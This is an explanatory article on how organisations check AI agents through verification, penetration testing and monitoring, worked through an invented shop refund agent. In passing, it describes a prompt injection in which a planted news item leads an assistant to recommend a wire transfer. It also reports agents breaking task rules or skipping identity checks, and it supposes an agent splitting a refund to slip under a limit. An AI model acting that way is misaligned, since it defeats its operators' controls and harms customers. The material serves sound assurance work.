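# Verification, Penetration Testing and Monitoring of AI Agents: What Each Can and Cannot Establish

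## What an AI agent is and the three ways of checking one

An AI agent is a language model (software that generates text) inside a program that lets it choose actions and carry them out with tools over many steps. A chatbot can explain to a customer how refunds work, while an agent can also look up the order, decide that the customer is owed a refund, and pay it.

That makes an agent's mistakes more harmful. An organisation that uses an agent has three main ways of checking it. Verification compares the agent with a written specification of what it may do. A penetration test is an authorised attack on it. Monitoring measures what it does once it is in use. A good result means something different in each case, so doing more of one check does not substitute for another, and a buyer who confuses them can end up trusting an agent for a bad reason.

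### The parts of an agent

In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, and issues refunds of up to $200 on its own. A member of staff has to approve larger refunds.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies that deploy agents, lists the parts of an agent, and the list fits this one well. The model reasons and plans. The instructions describe the agent's role and limits in ordinary prose, here perhaps two pages on the shop's refund policy. The tools are functions the model can call, with separate ones to fetch an order, pay a refund, send a request to a member of staff and reply to the customer. Permissions determine what each tool can touch, so the agent might be able to read the order database but not edit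 it. Memory holds earlier correspondence and anything else the agent stores for later. The system also has a log and further controls, such as the approval step. On IMDA's scale of human involvement, the shop has chosen "agent operates, human approves", where only critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, wait for a person.

Whoever checks the agent has to check the whole assembly. The same model with a differently worded refund policy, or a refund tool with wider permissions, is a different agent for this purpose. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a standard on AI testing, gives the example of an organisation that wants to assess its system's security but examines only the model. The organisation's findings would not describe the system's security, because they would leave out the infrastructure.

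### Why one email can lead to different runs

A trajectory is the record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs during a single run. Suppose a customer writes that a $45 kettle arrived cracked. The trajectory would contain the model's reasoning that it needs the order details, the call to the lookup tool, the details it returned, the call to the refund tool for $45, the payment system's confirmation and the reply to the customer. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that checks on agents should start from this record, because many failures are visible nowhere else. For example, the reply to the customer would read the same if the agent had issued the refund without looking up the order.

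Send the same email again and the trajectory may come out differently. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain why with a simple model of the loop, and they too use a customer-support agent with refund tools as their example. At the start of each round the agent has a state S, made up of the user's goal, the conversation, the memory, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The model turns S into an output Y. The program parses Y into an action A, the action produces an observation O, and all of this goes into the next state:

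S → Y → A → O → next S

Variation can enter at every arrow. In the first step, the model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and the program usually draws one at random. A slightly different draw can turn "look up the order" into "ask for a photo", and the later steps follow from that. In principle, fixing the random seed removes this source of variation, because the same model, context, drawing procedure and numerical conditions then give the same output.

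The shop controls only some of those conditions. A hosted model processes requests from many clients in batches, and the mix of requests in a batch can slightly change the arithmetic. The agent's memory may have changed since the last run. A timeout may make the program take a different path. The order database is also live, so a parcel that was in transit at nine o'clock may have arrived by ten, even if the seed is fixed.

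Differences between runs of the same agent on the same task are large enough to matter. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks each token. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. They were not repeatable even at temperature 0, where the program should always pick the most likely token. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. With five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times.

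Those models were fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. Stronger ones are more consistent, but their results still vary between runs. *ReFold* (2026), a paper on compressing an agent's working context, reports results for seven configurations that each ran twice on the same 50 tasks. One configuration solved 39 tasks in the first run and 37 in the second. Although the totals were close, eight tasks had different outcomes, with five going from success to failure and three from failure to success.

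Whether an agent breaks rules also varies from run to run, which is more worrying for a shop. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked three agents, each on two models, to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each pairing 52 times under fixed settings. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, so someone who checked a single run would have had about a 97% chance of seeing no breach. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, so someone choosing by score alone would have picked a run that broke the rules.

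Repeated runs of an agent often differ in detail and less often in plan. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured agreement between repeated runs on a scale from 0 to 1, using 1,140 runs of older models on office tasks. The order of tool calls scored 0.87, and the arguments (the values the agent passes to a tool) scored 0.69. When requests were vague, agreement on arguments fell to 0.52. Yagubyan found the differences in arguments mostly harmless, since a search for "alice" returns the same contact as a search for "Alice". This is less reassuring for the refund agent, because one of its arguments is a sum of money and customers' emails are often vague.

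A single good run is therefore weak evidence about an agent. An agent should be judged on all the runs it might produce, and the checks differ in which of those runs they cover.

### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether the agent, as built and configured, meets its specification, which is a written, checkable statement of what the agent may, must and must not do. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, an entry in an online systems engineering handbook, collects definitions from engineering standards, in which verifying a system means confirming with objective evidence that it fulfils its specified requirements. One of the shop's requirements is that no refund above $200 goes out without approval, so the verifier looks for evidence that none does.

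Validation checks whether the specification itself was the right one. According to the standards quoted in SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, verification shows that a system was built correctly, while validation shows that it was the right system to build. LIMSWiki's *Software verification and validation* explains that validation therefore also covers whether the requirements were expressed correctly.

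Suppose the shop's specification allowed refunds only to the person who placed the order. An agent that always followed this rule would pass verification, but it would also refuse refunds to everyone who had received a broken kettle as a present. No amount of further verification would reveal this problem, because the agent would be doing exactly what the specification required.

NIST points out that validation requires an understanding of the use case and the organisation's needs, while verification does not. A software supplier can verify the agent against the shop's rules without having dealt with the shop's customers, but validating it requires someone who knows the shop.

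This vocabulary is not quite settled for AI. In August 2026 NIST published a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, and asked for public comments on, among other things, how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation. When a supplier describes an agent as "verified", it is worth asking which document it was verified against.

### Penetration tests, scans and red teams

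The usual British definition of a penetration test comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, whose *CHECK penetration testing* describes it as a way of gaining assurance in an IT system's security by trying to breach some or all of it, "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The test needs authorisation from the system's owner. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the UK government's guidance for teams that build public services, also requires explicit consent from any third-party supplier whose software the team wants to include. For the shop, that supplier could well be the company that hosts the model.

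People often confuse penetration tests with vulnerability scans. A scan automatically searches for known weaknesses, such as out-of-date server software, and lists them. According to CIS, the Center for Internet Security, a penetration tester goes further and exploits the weaknesses to see how far an attacker could get and which business processes or data they could harm. That takes human judgement, and NCSC's *Vulnerability scanning tools and services* acknowledges that scanning cannot match the breadth or depth of this work. A conventional scanner pointed at the shop would examine the servers the agent runs on, while a penetration tester would also write to the agent and try to get money out of it.

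Sources disagree somewhat about what penetration testing is for. The NCSC's page on its CHECK scheme recommends it as a great way of finding vulnerabilities. *Penetration testing (Pen testing)*, from Ministry of Testing, a professional community of software testers, says it should not be the primary way of finding them. It compares penetration testing to a financial audit, where the finance team tracks the money every day and outsiders check whether the team's processes are good enough. On this view, a company that relies on penetration testers to discover its agent's weaknesses is already doing something wrong.

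Red teaming is a wider term than penetration testing, and its meaning varies. In conventional security, according to the control text in myctrl.tools' *CA-8(2) Penetration Testing*, a red team exercise extends a penetration test by examining how well the whole organisation, including its staff and procedures, can defend itself. In AI, red teaming means adversarial testing in general, covering harmful behaviour as well as security breaches. NIST criticises some common uses of the term in AI for conflicting with each other and with its uses in other fields. In the AI sense, provoking the refund agent into insulting a customer would be a red-teaming result but not a penetration-testing one, whereas provoking it into paying a stranger would be both, because that breaches a security boundary.

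### Monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-4, defines "post-deployment" and "monitoring" separately. Post-deployment is the period after an AI system has gone into at least partial operation. Monitoring is any type of measurement, including tracking, evaluation and data collection, and it may be continuous.

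This is deliberately broad. The six categories, derived from three workshops and 87 papers, cover whether the system still works as intended, its infrastructure, its dealings with people, its security, its legal compliance, and whether it promotes human flourishing. The shop's first concern is presumably just whether the agent is paying the right people the right amounts.

Taken literally, the definition of monitoring would also cover a penetration test on the live agent, since that too is a measurement after deployment. It is more useful to distinguish the two by where their inputs come from. A penetration tester supplies inputs chosen to cause trouble, while monitoring in the ordinary sense measures what the agent does with the inputs customers send.

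### The kind of claim each check aims at

Verification aims to show that the agent obeys the rules in every run within a stated scope, whatever email arrives. If the shop limits the scope to emails in English about orders from the past two years, a pass covers only those emails. Such a claim is very hard to establish, because even after a thousand clean runs the next one could break a rule, while a single unapproved refund of $250 would refute it. For some conventional software, engineers can prove a claim like this mathematically. NIST considers such formal verification not generally achievable for large models, and warns that many findings about AI systems will only be probabilistic. The evidence will therefore usually support a weaker claim than one about every run.

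A penetration test aims to show that at least one attack available to an attacker works. Testers who extract $500 from the shop with a cleverly written email have proved that the attack is possible, and they can hand over the email as evidence. A report with no findings proves much less, only that these testers did not get in during the fortnight they had. The US government's catalogue of security controls, in the passage reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, describes a penetration test as a gauge of resistance within constraints of time, resources and skills.

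Monitoring supports claims about the runs observed so far. For example, it might show that two of last month's refunds went over the limit without approval and the rest did not. This finding can be reliable if the log is complete and the rule applied to it is the right one. It does not extend to next month, when customers may write about different things or the supplier may have updated the model. Such changes in the agent's behaviour or conditions of use, away from what the testers saw, are called drift.

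Verification and attack can take place before release and again alongside monitoring once the agent is live. *Vulnerability and penetration testing* tells teams to run penetration tests frequently while they build, to bring in an outside tester before the service reaches public beta or handles real users' data, and to reassess its security regularly, especially during major changes. UKHSA's *Penetration testing*, the UK Health Security Agency's standard for its own developers, requires a test before the first release, at least once a year after that, and after any significant change of architecture, so most of a system's tests will take place while it is live. The shop can also repeat its verification whenever it rewrites the instructions or changes the model. Monitoring has the most fixed timing of the three, but it can also start early, because a pilot with fifty real customers already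 counts as partial working operation.

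## Writing down what the agent may do

A verifier needs a specification to compare the agent with. The shop already has its two-page refund policy, but it wrote the policy to guide the agent, and a verifier can't check the agent against a sentence such as "be generous with loyal customers". Two recent formats are meant to fill this gap. One is a plain-language form that a manager could complete, and the other is a mathematical definition.

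### The Worker Remit

The Worker Remit is part of Praxen, an open-source tool that compares an agent's declared policy with evidence such as its code, settings and logs. Exabeam, the security company that released the tool, describes the remit as a policy contract.

Praxen's *Specification* requires six sections. The shop's remit would open with the agent's identity and mission, which is to settle refund requests about this shop's orders. The second section would list its authorised capabilities, which are the tools, data sources and outside destinations it may use. The third would set behavioural constraints, which are rules about what it must always or never do. The fourth would name the authorised counterparties it may deal with, here customers with an order, the shop's staff and the payment company. The last two sections would list the actions that need a person's approval and the points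 at which the agent must halt or decline.

Praxen's *Worker Remit template* divides these sections further. It has a heading for work the agent should never do, even if instructed to, and its escalation rules specify which incidents stop the agent and which only alert the operator or go into the log. Any communication channel missing from the remit is unauthorised by default. An entry that names a tool should also state the limits on its use. In Praxen's *Worker Remit* for an office assistant called HelperBot, for example, the entry for reading files confines the agent to one directory.

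The remit doesn't describe how the agent works. Ideally, the operator could write it before anyone builds the agent and keep using it unchanged afterwards. This matters because if the shop copied its remit from the agent's code, the code would match the remit even if both were bad. For a similar reason, the tool reports a finding when the agent is listed as the remit's last editor.

Praxen's *Writing Worker Remits* proposes testing each rule by asking whether the tool could determine from the evidence about the agent whether the rule holds. "Tool calls beyond 20 per session require operator confirmation" passes this test. The tool marks rules that fail, such as "Use good judgment", as vague. The guide also advises operators to write "must" instead of "should", to list actual addresses instead of "the team", and to define what counts as approval and what happens when nobody is available to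 give it. According to the guide, operators can expect three or four rounds of revision before the policy and the agent match.

This is a good test of whether someone can check a rule, but not of whether the rule is sensible. A limit of 20 tool calls would pass even if it were pointless or cut off the agent halfway through a complicated refund.

### Six rules for the refund agent

A first draft of the shop's rules might look like this:

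1. The agent must look up an order before it pays a refund on it.
2. The agent must not pay a refund of more than $200 unless a member of staff has approved that payment.
3. The agent must pay refunds only to the card or account that paid for the order. If a customer asks for the money to go anywhere else, the agent must pass the request to staff.
4. The agent must not disclose anything about an order to anyone except the customer who placed it.
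5. The agent must be careful with suspicious requests.
6. The agent must not let refunds on one order add up to more than $200 unless a member of staff has approved the total.

For rules 2 and 6, approval means that a staff member has pressed a button in the refund system. A customer's email claiming that "Dana in support already agreed" does not count. If no staff member is available, the customer waits until one is.

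Rule 5 is vague, since two people reading the same trajectory could disagree about whether a request was suspicious and whether the agent was careful. A repaired version specifies a trigger and a response. If the request comes from an email address that is not on the order, or the order is more than 90 days old, the agent must pay nothing and pass the request to staff. Anyone with the order and the trajectory can check this, but the new rule no longer covers exactly what the shop cares about. It makes someone who received a kettle as a present wait for a staff member, and it does not stop a fraudster who has a recent order and the right email address.

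Rule 6 covers a case that rule 2 misses. Suppose a customer wants $500 back for an espresso machine, and the agent pays $200, then $200, then $100. Every payment is within the limit in rule 2, so someone who checks payments one at a time will find nothing wrong. Even if the customer is honest, an agent that is trying to be helpful and faces only a per-payment limit could decide to split the refund this way by itself.

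To apply rule 6, the checker adds the new payment to what the shop has already refunded on the order:

already refunded + new payment ≤ $200, or staff have approved the total

The first payment passes, since 0 + 200 = 200, but the second fails, since 200 + 200 = 400. This makes rule 2 strictly redundant, but it is worth keeping because it still works when the refund records are missing or wrong.

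It is easy to misjudge how far back the records must go. *The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) includes a similar rule in its example specification for a travel-booking agent, where total charges within a session must not exceed the user's budget. A total per session would be too weak for the shop, which needs a total per order because a customer could send three emails about the same order on three different days and start three sessions.

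### The Agent Operational Envelope

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define a specification as a tuple, an ordered list of five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

They call it the Agent Operational Envelope. Their own example is a compliance analyst at a financial firm, an agent that may flag suspicious transactions and file reports but may not approve loans. For the refund agent the parts could be:

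| Part | What it contains | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Π, permissions | Actions the agent may take | Look up an order, pay a refund, ask staff, reply to the customer |
| Σ, domain scope | Subjects it may reason about | Orders and refunds |
| Φ, safety properties | Conditions that must hold in every run | No customer sees another customer's order (rule 4) |
| Γ, governance constraints | Regulatory rules that limit its decisions | Refund limits and destinations (rules 2, 3 and 6) |
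| Λ, autonomy level | How independently it may act | L2 |

At autonomy level L0, a person approves every action, and at L1 a person approves the agent's plan. At L2, the agent acts within set bounds and escalates when its confidence is low. At L3, the highest level, the agent acts alone and reports afterwards. L2 is the closest match for the shop, although the shop's agent escalates based on the size of the refund rather than its confidence.

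Tuan and Sanyal derive these parts from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, concepts and regulations. A small shop probably has no ontology and would have to fill in the envelope by hand.

The advantage over a form is an exact definition of compliance. Write a trajectory as a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. It complies if and only if every step i satisfies all of the following:

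aᵢ ∈ Π
domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ
φ(sᵢ) is true for every φ in Φ
γ(sᵢ, aᵢ) is true for every γ in Γ

A step is compliant when the action is on the permitted list, the subject matter is within scope, every safety property is true of the current state, and every governance constraint is true of the state and the action together. One non-compliant step makes the whole trajectory non-compliant. The agent meets all four conditions when it pays $45 for the cracked kettle, but fails the governance condition when it pays $250 without approval.

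This formula does not include the autonomy level Λ, which the rest of the framework uses to set how many tests an agent must face and how high a score it needs. So if the shop set its agent to L0 and the agent paid a refund without asking anyone, the trajectory would still comply, provided that paying refunds was on the permitted list. The need for approval has to be added to Γ as a separate rule.

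The formula also applies to one step at a time, so whether it can detect the split $500 refund depends on what the shop puts into the state. If the state contains only the current email and the proposed payment, all three payments comply. If it also contains the total already refunded on the order, the constraint in Γ fails at the second payment. Rule 1 also needs history, though only a record from the current run that the agent has looked up the order. The same is true of the safety property in the compliance analyst's envelope that requires the agent to verify identity before account access. The format allows the state to include history but doesn't require it.

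Duties are harder to express than prohibitions. An agent that ignored every email would break none of the conditions, because it would never take a forbidden step. Tuan and Sanyal later extend the framework with temporal logic, a notation for rules that connect one moment to another. In it □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually":

□(amount > 10000 ⟹ ◇ file_ctr)

A formula can require the agent to eventually file a Currency Transaction Report whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000. The shop could similarly require that every request eventually gets a reply. But "eventually" sets no deadline, so nobody can show that a running agent has broken the rule. A useful rule would set one, such as two working days. The reporting formula also tests each transaction separately, so, as with split refunds, two transactions of $6,000 would not trigger it.

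### From plain language to formal rules

Few shop managers write temporal logic. They write sentences, and someone or something has to translate these into rules that a program can evaluate without judgement. Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases, is one possible target. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use it for rules about the history of an agent's run. Rule 2 could become:

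Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Over200(a), not HasApproval(a).

The program blocks action *a* if it is a refund, it is over $200, and it has no approval.

Translating by hand is slow. In one earlier study, researchers hand-coded 23 of the 88 rules in a policy for an agent that handles medical records. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses that study as its comparison and describes a program in which language models do the translation. The rules are written in Cedar, a language for access rules that Amazon Web Services released as open source. The program first derives a schema from the agent's tool definitions, so that rules can only refer to tools and fields that exist. A model then drafts rules from the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the policy documents. Ordinary software checks the draft for syntax errors, contradictions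 and rules that have no effect, and another model checks whether each rule matches the meaning of the original text. The drafting model then uses the problems found by both checks to revise the rules.

The software reliably checks the form of the rules, but whether they preserve the policy's meaning is left to the second model's judgment. The experiment does not show how good that judgment is, because it measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, not whether the agent could still do its job. On the ordinary tasks, with the agent's default tools, the rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. Rules that strict block useful writes as well as harmful ones, so a high blocking rate is poor evidence that the rules translate the policy faithfully.

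*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, gives more direct evidence that meaning is the weak point. It found that translations into formal languages are often well formed but wrong. Leading models write temporal-logic formulas with valid syntax more than 90% of the time, yet the formulas often fail to capture the intended property. On a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems, GPT-4o produced valid output 96.1% of the time and correct output 24.8% of the time. The best model with special training produced correct output 34.2% of the time.

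These percentages should not be applied to the shop. They come from a single benchmark, run on old models, in which the task was to describe planning problems rather than rules for agents. Dantas and colleagues give the result their lowest certainty rating. Newer models do much better. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six models 15 requirements from real software projects, five times each, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on the first attempt 83% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 75% of the time. Models released since may well do better.

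But the kind of error has stayed the same. Roughly a quarter of the formulas were wrong. The evaluators counted only two syntax errors, compared with 32 cases of missing logic and 23 in which the formula could be true even though the system had violated the requirement. Models did worst on a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two conditions, with 17% correct on the first attempt. They tended to write "if neither condition holds, the override is allowed". An if-then statement is automatically true when its "if" part is false, so this formula doesn't restrict the override when either condition holds.

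The same slip with rule 2 would look like this:

□(amount ≤ 200 ⟹ may_pay)

An unapproved refund of $250 satisfies this formula, because 250 is not at most 200. The correct version puts the payment on the left:

□(pay ∧ amount > 200 ⟹ approved)

Newcomb and Ochoa found that requirements about permission, exclusion and different roles were much harder for the models than ones with a plain trigger and response. This is a problem for agent specifications, which consist largely of permissions and exclusions. A verifier who uses the faulty formula will give false assurance that the agent never broke the refund limit.

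One safeguard is to translate the formal rules back into English. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model only fills in a fixed form for each sentence, and ordinary code turns the forms into rules, each labeled with the identifier of its source sentence. A model then rewrites every rule in English and compares it with the original sentence, and a person reviews the rules that the checks flag. A misreading that no check flags can still get through. Another safeguard, which takes less work, is to try each formal rule on a few cases with known answers. A single test with an unapproved $250 refund would have exposed the faulty version of rule 2.

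Translation also varies between runs, as agents' behavior does. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which describes a similar translator, warns that the same written policy can yield different formal rules on different attempts. The shop should therefore translate its policy once, review the resulting rules and reuse them.

The choice of language matters especially for rule 6, because Cedar is stateless and decides each request without a record of earlier ones. Mondl and colleagues leave rules about the order of actions and an agent's earlier decisions to future work. The shop could still use Cedar for rule 6 if another program supplied the running total with each request.

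### The requirement nobody thought of

Even a perfect translation covers only the rules somebody wrote down. Suppose the agent refunds $45 for the cracked kettle, but the payment system responds slowly and the refund tool reports a timeout even though the money has gone out. The agent tries again, and the customer receives $90. The agent looked up the order, stayed under $200 both times and in total, paid the right card, and disclosed nothing to a stranger. The email came from the right address, and the order was recent. All six rules hold, so a verifier would correctly report that the agent met its specification.

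The shop never wrote a rule that a refund must not exceed the price, presumably because it seemed too obvious. The omission is a failure of validation, so the shop will find it only by looking beyond its list of rules.

A good format makes such omissions less likely. The Praxen template has a heading for acceptable retry behaviour, and someone who had to fill it in might have thought of the timeout. The medical-records policy that Mondl and colleagues translated included a rule against repeating a write, which fired 173 times when they replayed the agents' runs. A model drafted that policy, and the researchers who developed it then expanded it through hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways in which a system's actions could cause harm. This is probably better than listing harms as they come to mind, but there is no complete list of possible harms to compare the result with, so nobody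 can say how many are missing.

Another partial remedy is to forbid whatever the specification does not expressly allow. This rules out actions nobody anticipated, such as issuing gift cards with a tool the agent somehow acquired. It would not stop the agent from refunding the kettle twice, because paying a refund is an allowed action. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their guarantee assumes that the policy faithfully represents what the user intends, and it does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

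### Specifications as infrastructure

Kumar and Jha think the problem is larger than any one company's omissions. They divide the oversight of AI into five layers, which are making behaviour legible, specifying what people want, controlling what the agent can reach, evaluating it, and escalating problems to people. The other four layers depend on specification, because someone has to define what a monitor should flag and what evaluation score is acceptable. They argue that specification is nonetheless the least mature layer. It lacks a shared vocabulary, design principles, standards for combining specifications, and governance practices such as review and version control. They want specifications to become infrastructure that domain experts can write and teams can combine, with owners and version histories, much like database designs.

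Their evidence for the diagnosis is thin. They looked at a range of agent frameworks, policy languages and published model policies and report what they did not find, but they leave a structured survey for later. They also say they would be wrong if existing work already meets the four criteria.

Some of what the paper says is missing already partly exists. The paper's comparison table lists "None" for specification under every criterion, but its text describes Cedar as having versioned governance practices. The Worker Remit has an owner, a version number and a test for good rules, which together form a modest set of design principles and governance practices. The complaint about vocabulary and combination is better supported. The $200 limit belongs under human approval in a Worker Remit but under governance constraints in an envelope, even though it is a house rule and not a regulation.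 A shop that had written one would have to write the other more or less from scratch.

The illustrative scenario that Kumar and Jha open with is also less clear-cut than they suggest. An assistant at a financial firm summarises news for client briefings. An attacker plants a news item telling the assistant to recommend a wire transfer, the assistant puts the recommendation into a draft email, and a busy manager sends it. They say the firm lacked a rule that a machine could check: news may inform a summary but may not lead to content that recommends an action.

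But the proposed rule fails the specificity test until someone defines what counts as recommending an action, and that is the hard part. "Clients may wish to review their exposure" is borderline, and a program would need a model or a person to decide. The firm could avoid that judgement by blocking every draft that depends on outside news, but then it would have no briefings. The rule is also easy to formulate now that the attack is known. In a more mature discipline, the firm would have had a better place to write the rule down, but might still not have thought of it in time.

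There is also no working system yet by which to judge the proposal. Kumar and Jha are building a prototype for agents that load data into warehouses, and they say that none of its components has been empirically validated. They chose that field partly because its rules largely exist already as informal engineering knowledge, which makes it an easier case than refunds.

The more modest benefit they also claim still holds. If the shop records which version of the specification was behind each decision to allow or block an action, then after the double kettle refund it can find out which rules were in force, see that none of them covered the case, and know whose job it is to add one. This requires an owner, a version number and a log, which the shop can have before the field agrees on a standard.

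## Checking the agent against its specification before release

Once the specification is written, the shop can check the agent against it before the agent serves real customers. It can compare the rules with the agent's code, settings and past runs, and it can run the agent on invented cases and count the failures. For a few rules, it can also prove that the software around the agent will block every breach. Only a proof supports a claim about all runs, and that claim is about the surrounding software rather than the agent itself.

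### Comparing the rules with the evidence

Exabeam released Praxen in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam launches Praxen, an open-source tool to verify AI agent behavior* (2026) describes it as a check to run before an agent goes live, ahead of the monitoring that Exabeam already sells.

The input is the Worker Remit and any evidence the operator can supply. Praxen's specification lists source files such as code, tool definitions and settings, files from a running deployment such as memory and action logs, and records of behaviour such as chat transcripts. The operator opens Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and tells it to apply Praxen's written instructions to the agent's folder. A language model reads the files and judges whether they match the remit. Praxen contains no coded detection rules because its developers think some questions, such as whether a file subtly expands what an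 agent can do, need judgement. The scan doesn't run the agent or change its files.

The check produces a report that quotes every checkable rule in the remit and gives it one of five statuses: verified, gap, partial, vague policy, or enforcement not possible. For each problem, the report gives a severity, a confidence level, where in the files the model found it, and a recommended fix.

For the refund agent, this method would find a serious problem. Suppose the settings file contains the refund tool's login credential for the payment company and shows that it permits refunds of any size. The $200 limit appears only in the agent's prose instructions, so rule 2 holds only as long as the model follows them. A scan should mark the rule as a gap and point to the line. Test runs could easily miss the problem, because the model might obey the limit in a thousand runs and later issue a $5,000 refund,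 which the credential would permit. A simple fix is for the shop to give the agent a credential capped at $200 and keep the unlimited one in the system where staff approve refunds.

The finding concerns what the agent could do and doesn't show that it would ever do it. It also depends on the evidence available to the model. If the shop sets the credential's limits on the payment company's website and the folder holds only the credential, the model can't see those limits. A scan of source files alone also can't directly observe behaviour. Praxen is supposed to lower its confidence where evidence is missing. "Verified" means that a model found a satisfactory control in the files it had.

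When Praxen scans a folder of 50 or more files, the session can run out of room and compress its earlier notes. This may lose findings, even though the final report looks complete. Praxen saves a draft so that such a scan can be recovered, but its developers mainly advise scanning only the agent's own files.

### Comparing the rules with recorded runs

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, which makes a similar comparison using trajectories. A language model extracts rules from the agent's instructions and tool definitions. For an airline's customer-service agent, it extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of steps. The model also predicts a plan and an end state for the task. Model-run evaluators then score the trajectory from 0 to 100 on different kinds of rule. The overall score is a weighted average, capped at the lowest score from any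 critical evaluator so that high scores elsewhere can't hide a critical failure.

AgentPex takes its rules from the agent's own instructions, so it cannot detect when those instructions are wrong. If the shop had typed $2,000 instead of $200, a $1,500 refund would pass.

Sharma and colleagues tried the tool on 424 trajectories from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The benchmark's own scoring checks whether the database and the agent's messages end up correct. Of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48 (83%) breached procedure at least once.

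That figure sounds worse than it is. Across all of Claude's runs, 449 of the 723 breaches were cases of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions forbade this, but it probably harmed nobody. In the paper's main example, a customer with seven flight bookings asks the agent to cancel the duplicates, and it cancels the right two. AgentPex marks it down partly for remarking that the itinerary "now makes more sense" and partly for not looking up the bookings again afterwards, a step that came from a plan AgentPex had generated itself.

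Other breaches matter a lot. The tool caught o4-mini skipping a required identity check seven times, even though the three models had similar overall scores. A shop would want to know about those seven cases but could ignore most of the 449 breaches, so a list of the breaches is much more useful than a count.

### How good the model's judgements are

Both tools depend on a language model's verdicts, and there is little direct evidence of how accurate those verdicts are. One of Praxen's criteria for working well is that a scan of a deliberately misconfigured agent produces at least one critical or high-severity finding. Praxen's *HelperBot Analysis Report* (2026) lists eight findings, three of them critical, so it meets that criterion. But this test doesn't measure how many flaws a scan misses or how often it raises false alarms about a sound agent.

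People checked 15 verdicts from one AgentPex evaluator and found that all 13 reported breaches were real. The other two were verdicts of compliance, so the check provides almost no evidence about how often the evaluator misses breaches. The evaluator's scores predicted only moderately well which tasks had failed under the benchmark's own scoring (0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of that mismatch may not be evaluator error, because an agent can follow procedure and still fail the task.

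*ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday tasks, compared its judge's verdicts with those of annotators who graded 290 decisions without seeing them. Where the annotators reached a consensus, the judge agreed with it 89.9% of the time. Agreement on safety criteria was about the same, but the judge's fail verdicts there were less reliable. Annotators confirmed only 10 of its 17 fails on safety, compared with 64 of 80 across all criteria. They confirmed 81 of its 84 passes on safety, so the judge missed three of the 13 safety failures the annotators found. These numbers are small, but a team using a judge like this would need a person to review every fail and a sample of the passes.

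Model judges handle narrow questions better than broad ones. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models' verdicts on coding agents with the majority votes of three annotators. The models' verdicts agreed strongly with the annotators' on specific checks, such as those on file reading. The models had difficulty judging whether an agent had followed its instructions overall, which requires tracking every action through a long log. "Did the agent look up the order before it issued the refund?" is therefore a better question than "Did the agent follow the refund policy?"

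Checks also vary in how repeatable their results are. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) ran its judges several times on the same trajectories and measured how consistent each judge was with itself, where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.91 on the choice of tools and above 0.70 on nearly everything, but were less consistent on the quality of plans and logical consistency. Praxen's maintainers compare new versions by their mean scores on test targets and tolerate variation within a band. They also warn that some outputs are not stable across runs or models. Because of this variation, a team that finds no gap in one scan should scan again.

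A judge can be very consistent and still be wrong. On τ²-bench, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that a judge agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. Some of that gap may arise because the two were assessing different things. Still, a supplier who offers the 98.2% as proof of quality has shown only that the judge's verdicts are repeatable. Inconsistency among human raters does not always explain such gaps. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' ratings had an average correlation of 0.967.

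The simplest remedy is to give the model fewer rules to judge. Sharma and colleagues suggest separating rules that ordinary code can check from rules that need judgement. For the shop, code can check rules 1, 2, 3 and 6 by comparing tool calls with the order and payment records. Rule 4, on disclosing order details, partly needs judgement, because the agent could phrase a disclosure in many ways.

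### Running simulated scenarios

The shop has to run the agent to find out what it will do with an email it hasn't seen, because scanning files and reviewing old runs don't show this. The test needs a copy of the agent, a fake order database and payment system, and a set of scenarios, each with a statement of what should happen. The tester runs each scenario, often with another model playing the customer, and records the trajectory. A program, model or person then marks each trajectory as a pass or a fail, which gives a pass rate and a list of failures.

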